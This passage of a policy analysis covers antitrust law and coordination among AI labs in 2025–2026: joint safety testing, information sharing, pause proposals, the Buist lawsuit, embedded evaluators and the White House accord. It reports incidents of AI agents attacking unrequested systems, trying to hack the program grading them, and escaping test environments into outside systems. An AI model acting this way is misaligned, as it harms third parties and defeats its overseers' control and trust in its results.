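Most other cooperation on safety carries much less risk. Felstead thinks joint testing, sharing accident reports and building models together for safety research are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most such projects under the rule of reason. Regulators also have limited budgets and do not investigate competitors merely for meeting. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, likewise argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the public debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

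The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some research projects extra antitrust protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to organisations that develop standards. If the participants notify the government, a successful plaintiff can collect only its actual loss, so the $1.5 billion in damages in the earlier example would fall to $500 million. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover labs that design tests together or exchange technical benchmarks.

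The act doesn't protect agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product, divide up markets, or exchange price and cost information that the joint project doesn't reasonably need. Labs could therefore design a common test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons. If they also agreed not to release any model that fails, the arrangement would resemble a pausing agreement.

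Standards can also harm competition by shutting out newcomers. Another respondent to the Chamber's survey warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, asked regulators to treat joint safety standards favourably only if they remain open and do not discriminate.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may soon test what antitrust law allows. They plan to start a safety standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They can move faster without waiting for officials, but if the three largest competitors write the rules by themselves, start-ups and courts have more reason to be suspicious.

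### Joint tests and shared information

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's models, partly to show that rival labs could work together on safety. Felstead praises the exercise. Its main limitation was that each lab tested only models the other had already released, so the results could improve later models but came too late to stop or delay the launch of the ones tested.

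Felstead suggests that fear of antitrust law may have been one reason for this limit. That is a guess, and a wish to protect trade secrets would explain the limit equally well. The legal concern is real, though, because a lab that tests a rival's unreleased model learns roughly what the rival will sell next and perhaps when, and competitors can use such information to coordinate without discussing it. An outside tester could avoid much of this problem by examining both models and reporting only the safety results.

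Labs share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum has a fund that pays for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an agreement among members to share information. Felstead notes that the Forum has published very little about how this works. Outsiders can't tell whether a member that finds a dangerous capability warns the others within a day, or at all.

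It's also unclear how much the forum's members may legally share. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the FTC issued a statement meant to reassure companies that exchange information about cyberattacks. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, argues that this statement is out of date. It deals with technical details such as the internet addresses attackers use, whereas the forum now wants members to share information about weaknesses in the models themselves, including jailbreaks and corrupted training data.

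By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum for a more commercial purpose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that they had begun to share information on distillation, which means training a model on answers extracted from another company's model. Later that month, the White House accused foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to help American companies coordinate against it.

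This shows that bitter rivals can work together despite the legal uncertainty when they all benefit. It is weak evidence that they would share information that could hurt them. A lab that warns others about a copying attempt protects its own product as well as theirs, but a lab that admits its model failed a safety test may lose customers to the labs it told. The antitrust risk would also rise if the labs moved from sharing evidence of copying to agreeing on which customers to refuse.

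In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early access to a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, so that they could fix their software before attackers found the same flaws. Within weeks, a writer for the competition policy site ProMarket warned that the coalition risked violating section 1 of the Sherman Act. Nothing suggests that the warning stopped the project. But if companies can face such a warning for fixing security flaws, their lawyers have some reason to be nervous about more ambitious cooperation.

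### Did antitrust law make the 2023 pledges vague?

In its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* of 6 June 2023, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain how far labs could coordinate on safety under current antitrust law. It thought that "sensible coordination around consumer-friendly standards seems possible", but wanted official guidance, and it repeated the request in a public summary, *Charting a path to AI accountability*. Six weeks after the comment, Anthropic and six other companies made their pledges at the White House.

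Having the government as broker probably lowered the legal risk in practice, because federal officials would have been embarrassed to sue seven companies over safety promises they had just praised. But the White House can't legally give companies permission to break antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of gasoline argued that federal officials had known about their plan and approved it. The Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity. State attorneys general and private customers could also have sued, whatever the White House thought.

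A president who wanted to give labs firmer antitrust protection could try section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It allows the president to arrange voluntary agreements with industry to help provide for the national defence, and it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over actions they take under those agreements. The 2023 pledges were made without it, and there was little need for it because no company had promised to hold a product back.

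The companies may have chosen vague wording because they feared antitrust law. The timing fits, since at least one signatory had already told the government that it did not know what the law allowed. A lawyer worried about antitrust would have objected to a common danger level at which all seven companies had to stop, and the pledges contain none.

But this is conjecture. Anthropic's comment does not mention the pledges, and no signatory appears to have said that antitrust law shaped them. It also doesn't explain most of the vague wording well, because a company can set deadlines for its own tests and reports without restricting anyone's output. Anthropic published a much more precise policy by itself that September, and sixteen companies accepted a common deadline at Seoul in 2024.

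In its comment, Anthropic also supported stricter rules. It recommended that the government require outside testing before release, and that companies halt the release of any model that exceeded a set risk level and lacked adequate safeguards. These rules would have posed no antitrust problem as laws, because obeying a legal requirement isn't a conspiracy. Antitrust law may help explain why the companies made no joint promise to stop. A simpler explanation for the rest is that companies dislike making promises they could later be proven to have broken.

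### The missing guidelines

Regulators did not give Anthropic the guidance it wanted, and in December 2024 the Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been in place since 2000. The guidelines explained when the agencies would apply the rule of reason and set out "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies would not normally challenge. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it.

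The safety zones would have been little use to the leading labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together almost certainly have more than a fifth of the market, and it is hard to name three independent rivals doing equivalent research. But companies could at least learn from the guidelines how officials would reason about a case. When the agencies withdrew the guidelines, they said the text failed to address modern business and fast-changing technologies such as AI. They offered no replacement and encouraged companies to read the statutes and court decisions instead, according to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*. The 2014 statement on cybersecurity stayed in force.

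Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026, when he was chairman, the FTC and the Department of Justice opened an inquiry into new guidelines. In the Department's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment*, Ferguson said that the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment" and left millions of businesses without guidance. The agencies asked which topics, technologies and legal developments the new guidelines should cover. Their examples included data sharing and algorithmic pricing, but not AI safety.

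Several organisations raised AI safety anyway. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a safe harbour, meaning conduct that regulators promise in advance not to challenge, for joint work on AI safety and security. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, wanted courts to apply the rule of reason to cooperation on standards and safety tests, with safe harbours where appropriate. The venture capital firm a16z (2026) supported safe harbours for evaluating models and sharing information about their misuse.

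None of these proposals clearly allows a joint pause, and some suggest it would not be protected. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would deny protection to naked agreements on output. In a16z's view, exchanges of companies' future output and innovation plans should remain "highly suspect", but labs would find it hard to coordinate a pause without sharing such plans.

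### A safe harbour or an exemption

New guidelines would be quicker to write than a law, and regulators could revise them as the technology changed. Most respondents to the Chamber's survey opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. They were still asking for it in mid-November 2026, nearly nine months after the inquiry opened. But guidelines would have limited force, because private plaintiffs could still sue and the next administration could withdraw the guidelines again.

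A lab could also ask the Department of Justice to review a particular plan. The department can reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable letter states only the department's present intentions. Felstead knew of no lab that had tried this by 2025, and suggests that labs may fear the department would decline to say, which would draw attention to their plan and still leave them not knowing whether it would sue.

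Congress could give much stronger protection. In 2015, it exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information on cyber threats. In 2025, the Law Reform Institute adapted the idea to AI in model legislation that would let companies exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce the risks of frontier models. In July 2026, Senators Banks and Schiff backed a narrow exemption for labs that share information on threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill of this kind so that antitrust law does not deter legitimate work on AI security.

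The case for protecting shared warnings is strong. If one lab discovers a new way to get past its safeguards, the others may have the same weakness, and customers are unlikely to lose anything if the labs fix it quickly. If a lawyer takes three weeks to approve the warning, the delay does real harm. Protecting an agreement to pause is much more controversial, because customers lose something when every leading lab stops at the same time.

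Felstead suggests that Congress could amend the research act to allow pauses and other restrictions on output that have a demonstrable link to a specific danger, as long as labs agree on them through a process that is transparent, limited in time and open to review. These conditions matter because labs might want to slow down for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips or an old product that still sells well. If an exemption let labs decide for themselves when danger justified a pause, they could describe a pause made for either of these reasons as a safety measure.

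After Anthropic's chief executive asked in September 2026 for antitrust permission to coordinate a slowdown, FTC chair Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption were asking for barriers to protect them from challengers (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal opinion, but the administration later called the labs' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao (2026)) calls the request "a ruse".

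The suspicion is reasonable, since an established lab could profit from a slower race whether or not the slowdown made the world safer. But it is a much stronger argument against letting labs run a pause than against pausing at all. If Congress required every developer to stop at a specified danger level, the labs would need no antitrust exemption, and even companies that had refused to sign any pledge would have to stop. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

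## The September 2026 calls to slow down and the lawsuit over them

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked for a way for the leading AI labs to slow down together, and more than a thousand of their employees then did the same. On 12 September, Amodei asked for antitrust permission in an essay. Within a week, several rivals had publicly agreed with him and four customers had sued.

### How the call developed

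According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic warned on 4 June that AI systems might soon design and build their own successors with little human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. At the end of the warning, *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that it "expect[ed]" to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

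That offer could not take effect in June because it also depended on systems for checking that labs around the world had stopped, and nobody had built them. Anthropic wrote that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a lab that secretly continued while the others paused could take the lead. Arms control treaties have solved similar problems, but only after decades. Anthropic could have paused alone immediately, but it thought this would mostly change which lab was in front.

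Outlook Business reported that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, thought Anthropic was trying to get people talking before its expected stock market listing about an option it did not plan to take. Felstead was more encouraged, because a market leader had said publicly that it was prepared to halt its most lucrative products. The statement can't show whether Anthropic is sincere, because the company gives up nothing by making the promise while its conditions are impossible to meet.

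On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatories by 19 September. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any lab to slow down. They reasoned that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. This account from people inside the race matches the theory of a safety race. The letter also gave each chief executive some evidence that staff at rival labs shared the worry, although employees don't decide when a lab trains its next model.

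In his September essay, Amodei went further and argued that the labs had to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that progress had sped up sharply since about the start of summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet.

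He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones. He now believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

His plan had three steps:

1. Each lab gives embedded evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
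2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of the other labs. He made no unconditional promise about the limits on progress, because those needed the whole industry. He said that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would require government support. But he saw the evaluators as the way to verify any later promise about speed, which could supply part of what had been missing in June.

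According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, he asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without the discussions themselves creating a legal problem. Governments would not have to take part.

### What the rivals promised

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", called evaluators with employee-like access a great idea, and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that pacing had been a primary topic inside the company in recent weeks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (by then part of SpaceX), wrote only "Dario is right".

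Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call that day, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed it over the weekend, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026). Two days before the essay, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips, had publicly opposed slowing down.

The only promise in Altman's reply that outsiders could check concerned evaluators. He and the others endorsed an aim on speed, but none of them appears to have named a rate of progress, a date or a way of measuring either. A lab could therefore have agreed with Amodei that Saturday and still trained its next model as planned.

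The labs had also been talking before the essay appeared. Altman said on 14 September that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. The next day, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

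Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the lab they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, on terms that gave them less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it announced agreements with four organisations.

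| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators** | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| **Access** | Employee-like for six METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| **Publication** | METR publishes and Anthropic has no veto | Each organisation publishes independently |
| **What the lab can hold back** | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

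OpenAI brought in more organisations, which makes it harder for one friendly evaluator to dominate the assessment. Anthropic's terms for METR look somewhat stronger on the points that matter most to a rival. An evaluator with a fixed scope may miss cuts to safety work elsewhere in the lab, and a delayed report may arrive after the launch it should have informed. But OpenAI can only request a delay, not impose one, and much will depend on how it uses that right.

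On 5 November, METR published an early report from its access at Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR stated its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

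A rival reading the assessment therefore has to trust METR's judgement on a question that METR itself found uncertain. Relying on METR may be enough for simpler promises. If Anthropic promised not to start a training run before January, METR could confirm in one sentence that it had kept the promise, without revealing anything useful about the model. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could also tell each lab whether the other had kept such a promise. But if its findings also obliged both labs to stop, the arrangement would resemble the shared auditor that Felstead thinks carries a substantial antitrust risk.

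Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that some banking regulators place inside banks. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a damaging report, but it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a launch. Similarly, a regulator backs the nuclear industry's institute but not the chemical industry's voluntary program.

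### Did one pledge produce another?

OpenAI's agreements are one of the clearest examples of a race to the top. Both the practice and the competitor are known, unlike in Amodei's story about recruits. Anthropic made a specific promise, Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match it, and within about two months both labs had agreements with evaluators.

But several other things were pushing OpenAI the same way. Its agents had just caused the incident that frightened Amodei, and METR had published an investigation of it in August. The labs had been in contact for weeks, so Altman may have known what was coming and had his answer ready. On 29 September, leading companies also signed a White House accord pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic cited both that accord and its own September pledge when it announced METR's access, and OpenAI had the same two reasons by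 November.

Anthropic's pledge probably influenced when OpenAI acted and what form of access it offered, though OpenAI would probably have faced pressure to admit some outsiders anyway. The example is also weak evidence about whether a pledge could get rivals to slow down, because giving evaluators access takes staff time and may embarrass a lab but doesn't put it months behind its rivals. Labs had already copied one another's frameworks and perhaps their filters, which are also smaller burdens than slowing down.

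### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four consumers filed a class action in federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They allege that the four companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the allegations.

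The plaintiffs rely on press reports and named executives' public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. They argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed their agreement in public, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. They include Lehane's remark about several weeks of joint work in the same sequence.

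Amodei wrote that certain safety conversations would need a waiver. The plaintiffs reply that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption, and that no agency forced the companies to act. They also argue that the companies' request for a waiver shows they understood they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

The plaintiffs claim that customers are harmed because they would get better products more slowly than under full competition. They do not say that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to, since the Supreme Court rejected safety as a defence in the engineers' case.

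The weakest part of the lawsuit is probably its claim that the companies made an agreement. Altman's one definite promise was to admit evaluators, which doesn't restrict any company's output. It is hard to say what the companies are supposed to have agreed about speed, because the public statements contain no limit that any of them could break. Musk's three words are weak evidence of an agreement. Amodei also described limits on progress as still needing government support, which sounds more like a proposal than a finished deal.

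Damages would also be hard to prove. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay, before a slowdown could have had much effect on a product, and a jury would have to estimate how good a chatbot would have been if its maker had not slowed down. An injunction would be easier to justify, because a court can grant one to prevent a threatened loss.

Lehane's remark gives the plaintiffs their best opening. Rivals may legally discuss safety tests, but if the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand records from those weeks and find out whether anyone discussed release dates or training plans. They could also cite any later delay as evidence that a company was carrying out an agreement, even if the company had decided to delay on its own.

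The waiver argument would have the broadest effect if a court accepted it. In 2023, Anthropic asked regulators what the law allowed before it joined the White House pledges. A lab that expects a plaintiff to quote such a question in court has a good reason not to ask it, and regulators would then learn less about what the labs want to do.

### The dispute over a waiver

The federal government did not grant the waiver, and both the FTC chair and President Trump's administration suspected the labs of wanting protection from challengers. David Sacks, who had advised Trump on AI, had been harshly critical since June. He wrote that Anthropic warned of disaster while racing ahead, and that it wanted the government "to save us from... you". In November, according to Axios, he called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture".

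Critics outside the government had similar doubts. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reported two profitable quarters in a row. Karpf accepted that commercial competition made the dangers worse, but doubted that the industry could restrain itself when its moral concerns and its interests conflicted. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Hanley and Rao opposed the exemption but did not want all contact between labs to stop. They proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington offered better leadership.

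Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". For people worried about a safety race, this is the main attraction, because a careful lab no longer risks the payoff of 0. An antitrust lawyer would see in it the appeal of a cartel, whose members can all relax because none will take another's customers. The same agreement can fit both descriptions, and the difference is whether the labs use the time for safety work. An outsider would need something like METR's access to find out.

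The labs gave different answers to these suspicions. Altman said OpenAI would go ahead without an exemption, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI called for a slowdown just to get one. His answer also gave the Buist plaintiffs one of their best quotes.

Amodei answered at more length on 30 November, in the second part of his essay. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of Anthropic, strongly agreed with both points.

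An established company seeking protection would normally want the opposite, a shield against liability and a single federal rule that overrides state laws. This makes the charge of regulatory capture less convincing, though a large lab can still afford compliance more easily than a start-up. The proposal also needs no antitrust exemption for the parts that a law would make compulsory.

Labs that slowed down together under an American waiver could still face a case in Europe, where they also sell their products. Nobody had asked the European Union for permission, and Constantin notes that it stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004 and that its only soft safe harbour for standards written by competitors covers sustainability.

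### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice that year, but neither pause was part of a joint slowdown. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, as OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

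OpenAI gave its own reason for the second pause, which began eight days after Amodei's essay and two days after the lawsuit but was not a response to either. OpenAI resumed once it had dealt with the problem, and it did not make either pause depend on what a rival did. A lab that has lost control of a model has good reason to stop even if it cares only about itself. The pauses therefore show that OpenAI could stop for 11 days during intense competition, but they don't show that a shared pledge persuaded it to.

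### Anthropic's six-week delay

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which he called the delay very substantial in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead.

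Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wanted the law to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days.

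*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated the effects using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Putting off one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work |
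| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

A six-week delay gains so little time in this model because Anthropic put off only the training run. Its researchers kept working, so the run can use whatever they discover before it begins in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. He also made the generous assumption that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

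The estimate measures only time, but Amodei said the delay was meant to make one model safer and harder to steal. If Anthropic uses the six weeks well, the delay could do much more good than two or three extra days would. But a lab acting alone still has a serious problem, because Anthropic may lose six weeks against its rivals while everyone else gains a few days. That is close to the position of the lone careful lab in the payoff table.

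Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is small because a lab can keep doing research with its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their result doesn't independently support Lifland's, because both depend on the AI Futures Project's assumptions. Häggström (2026) used simpler arithmetic in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumed that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six 14-day waits would then delay those systems by only 84 days even if research stopped completely during each one, and he called the offer inadequate.

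A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought critics were overlooking other sacrifices, such as Anthropic moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Moving researchers may do more for safety than the delay, but it is harder for rivals to see than a postponed training run, which is already hard to check from outside.

Anthropic was leading by example, since it did not make the delay or the 14-day wait conditional on what its competitors did. In the first week of December, it was too early to tell whether OpenAI or Google would follow. Even if they did, the time gained would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for in September. Gould and Bostock estimate that even the 60-day wait he wants the law to impose would delay superintelligence by only about four months.

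## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's first essay, the leaders of six companies signed a safety accord with President Trump at the White House. Each company promised to monitor its own models, bring in an outside auditor and have its board review the results, but the companies did not agree to slow down. In December, they accepted dates for the first steps. The White House pledges of 2023 never had such dates.

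### Who signed and what they promised

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Five of these companies had also signed the 2023 pledges. xAI had not, and it is an important addition because it also had a poor record of publishing safety reports. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in July 2023, did not sign this time.

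The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
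2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer fills a gap in the 2023 pledges, which required companies to test only major public releases and so did not cover damage done by a model before release. Such damage had occurred several times by September 2026. Mascellino links the wording on hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems.

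The accord's full name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is misleading because the Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The OCC (2026), a federal banking regulator, now uses the term in guidance for bank examiners to refer to software for detecting fraud and serving customers. The accord covers "frontier models", so it applies to systems the companies are already building and selling.

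### The first deadlines

The accord had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on five dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Promise | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size, and whether it can stop a launch |
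| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor | What the auditor can see, and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline can be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether all six companies use the same minimum |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping the accord | Whether the meeting happens |

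The last promise is weaker than the others because the companies will only "aim" to keep it. Its timing is also odd, because the standards may not be ready until the day of the committee's deadline and the auditor may have started work only a month earlier. A committee could therefore meet on time, learn that the company has a team, an auditor and a set of standards, and find the company compliant before anyone has tested the controls.

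Anthropic and OpenAI may need to do little new work to meet the deadline for hiring an auditor. Both had agreements with outside evaluators by mid-November, and the accord allows an evaluator in place of an auditor. The December wording mentions only an auditor, but the companies would probably argue that it covers evaluators too. The deadline should be a better test of xAI and Nvidia, which had not announced anything similar to METR's access at Anthropic.

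### Who sets the standards and who checks them

The companies mostly set the standards themselves. In the accord, they agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices as models improve. In December, they promised "minimum internal standards", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. "Internal" suggests that each company will write its own, although the phrase could also mean a common minimum. The published accounts mention no official who has to approve the standards. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start could provide a shared set, but Meta, xAI and Nvidia would have to accept it.

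Each company also hires its own auditor, and presumably chooses and pays it. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but accounting rules determine what those auditors must check, and regulators can punish them for careless work. Descriptions of the accord mention no such rules. Anthropic has said that its evaluators should not depend on it financially, a condition that an audit firm earning most of its income from one lab would not meet.

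A larger problem is that the auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. One lab could search all its AI agents' activity for signs of hacking while another searches a random 1 per cent. Both would pass if their systems worked as designed, even though the second would miss most incidents. The outside audits of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had the same weakness.

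The auditors' findings go to the board committee. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that the boards will review them independently, and quotes Zuckerberg as saying the basic idea is to give the public and customers confidence in the technology. But neither that article nor the fuller accounts of the accord's text mention a duty to show the auditors' reports to the public, the government or the other signatories.

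Sending the reports to directors could still help, because it gives safety staff a way to reach the board when a chief executive ignores them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that had received the warnings directly might have asked what managers were doing about them. The committee's power would vary by company, though. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

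If an auditor finds a failure, the company is supposed to fix it. The published accounts give no deadline for repairs, no fine and no requirement to stop using the model in the meantime. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means a company that breaks it risks its reputation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to add a legal penalty for deception. A promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is much more precise than the 2023 promise to "work toward" sharing information, so a lie about keeping it would be easier to prove. The signatories also wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, which would help the FTC argue that the promise mattered to consumers. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, is a vice chair of the task force and attended the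 December meeting. It is unclear whether he would sue a signatory of an agreement that the president has praised as self-policing. The FTC would also have no deception case against a company that openly admitted missing the date.

### The accord and the 2023 pledges compared

| | July 2023 pledges | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | Seven companies, later sixteen | Six companies |
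| **Specific acts** | Test major releases, reward people who find flaws, mark AI-made images and audio | Monitor models in training and use, form a safety team, hire an auditor, set up board oversight |
| **Deadlines** | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, added in December |
| **Outside checks** | Outside testers, but no auditor | An auditor or evaluator at each company |
| **Reports to the public** | One for each major new model | None reported |
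| **Penalties** | None in the text | None reported |
| **Limit on the pace of development** | None | None reported |

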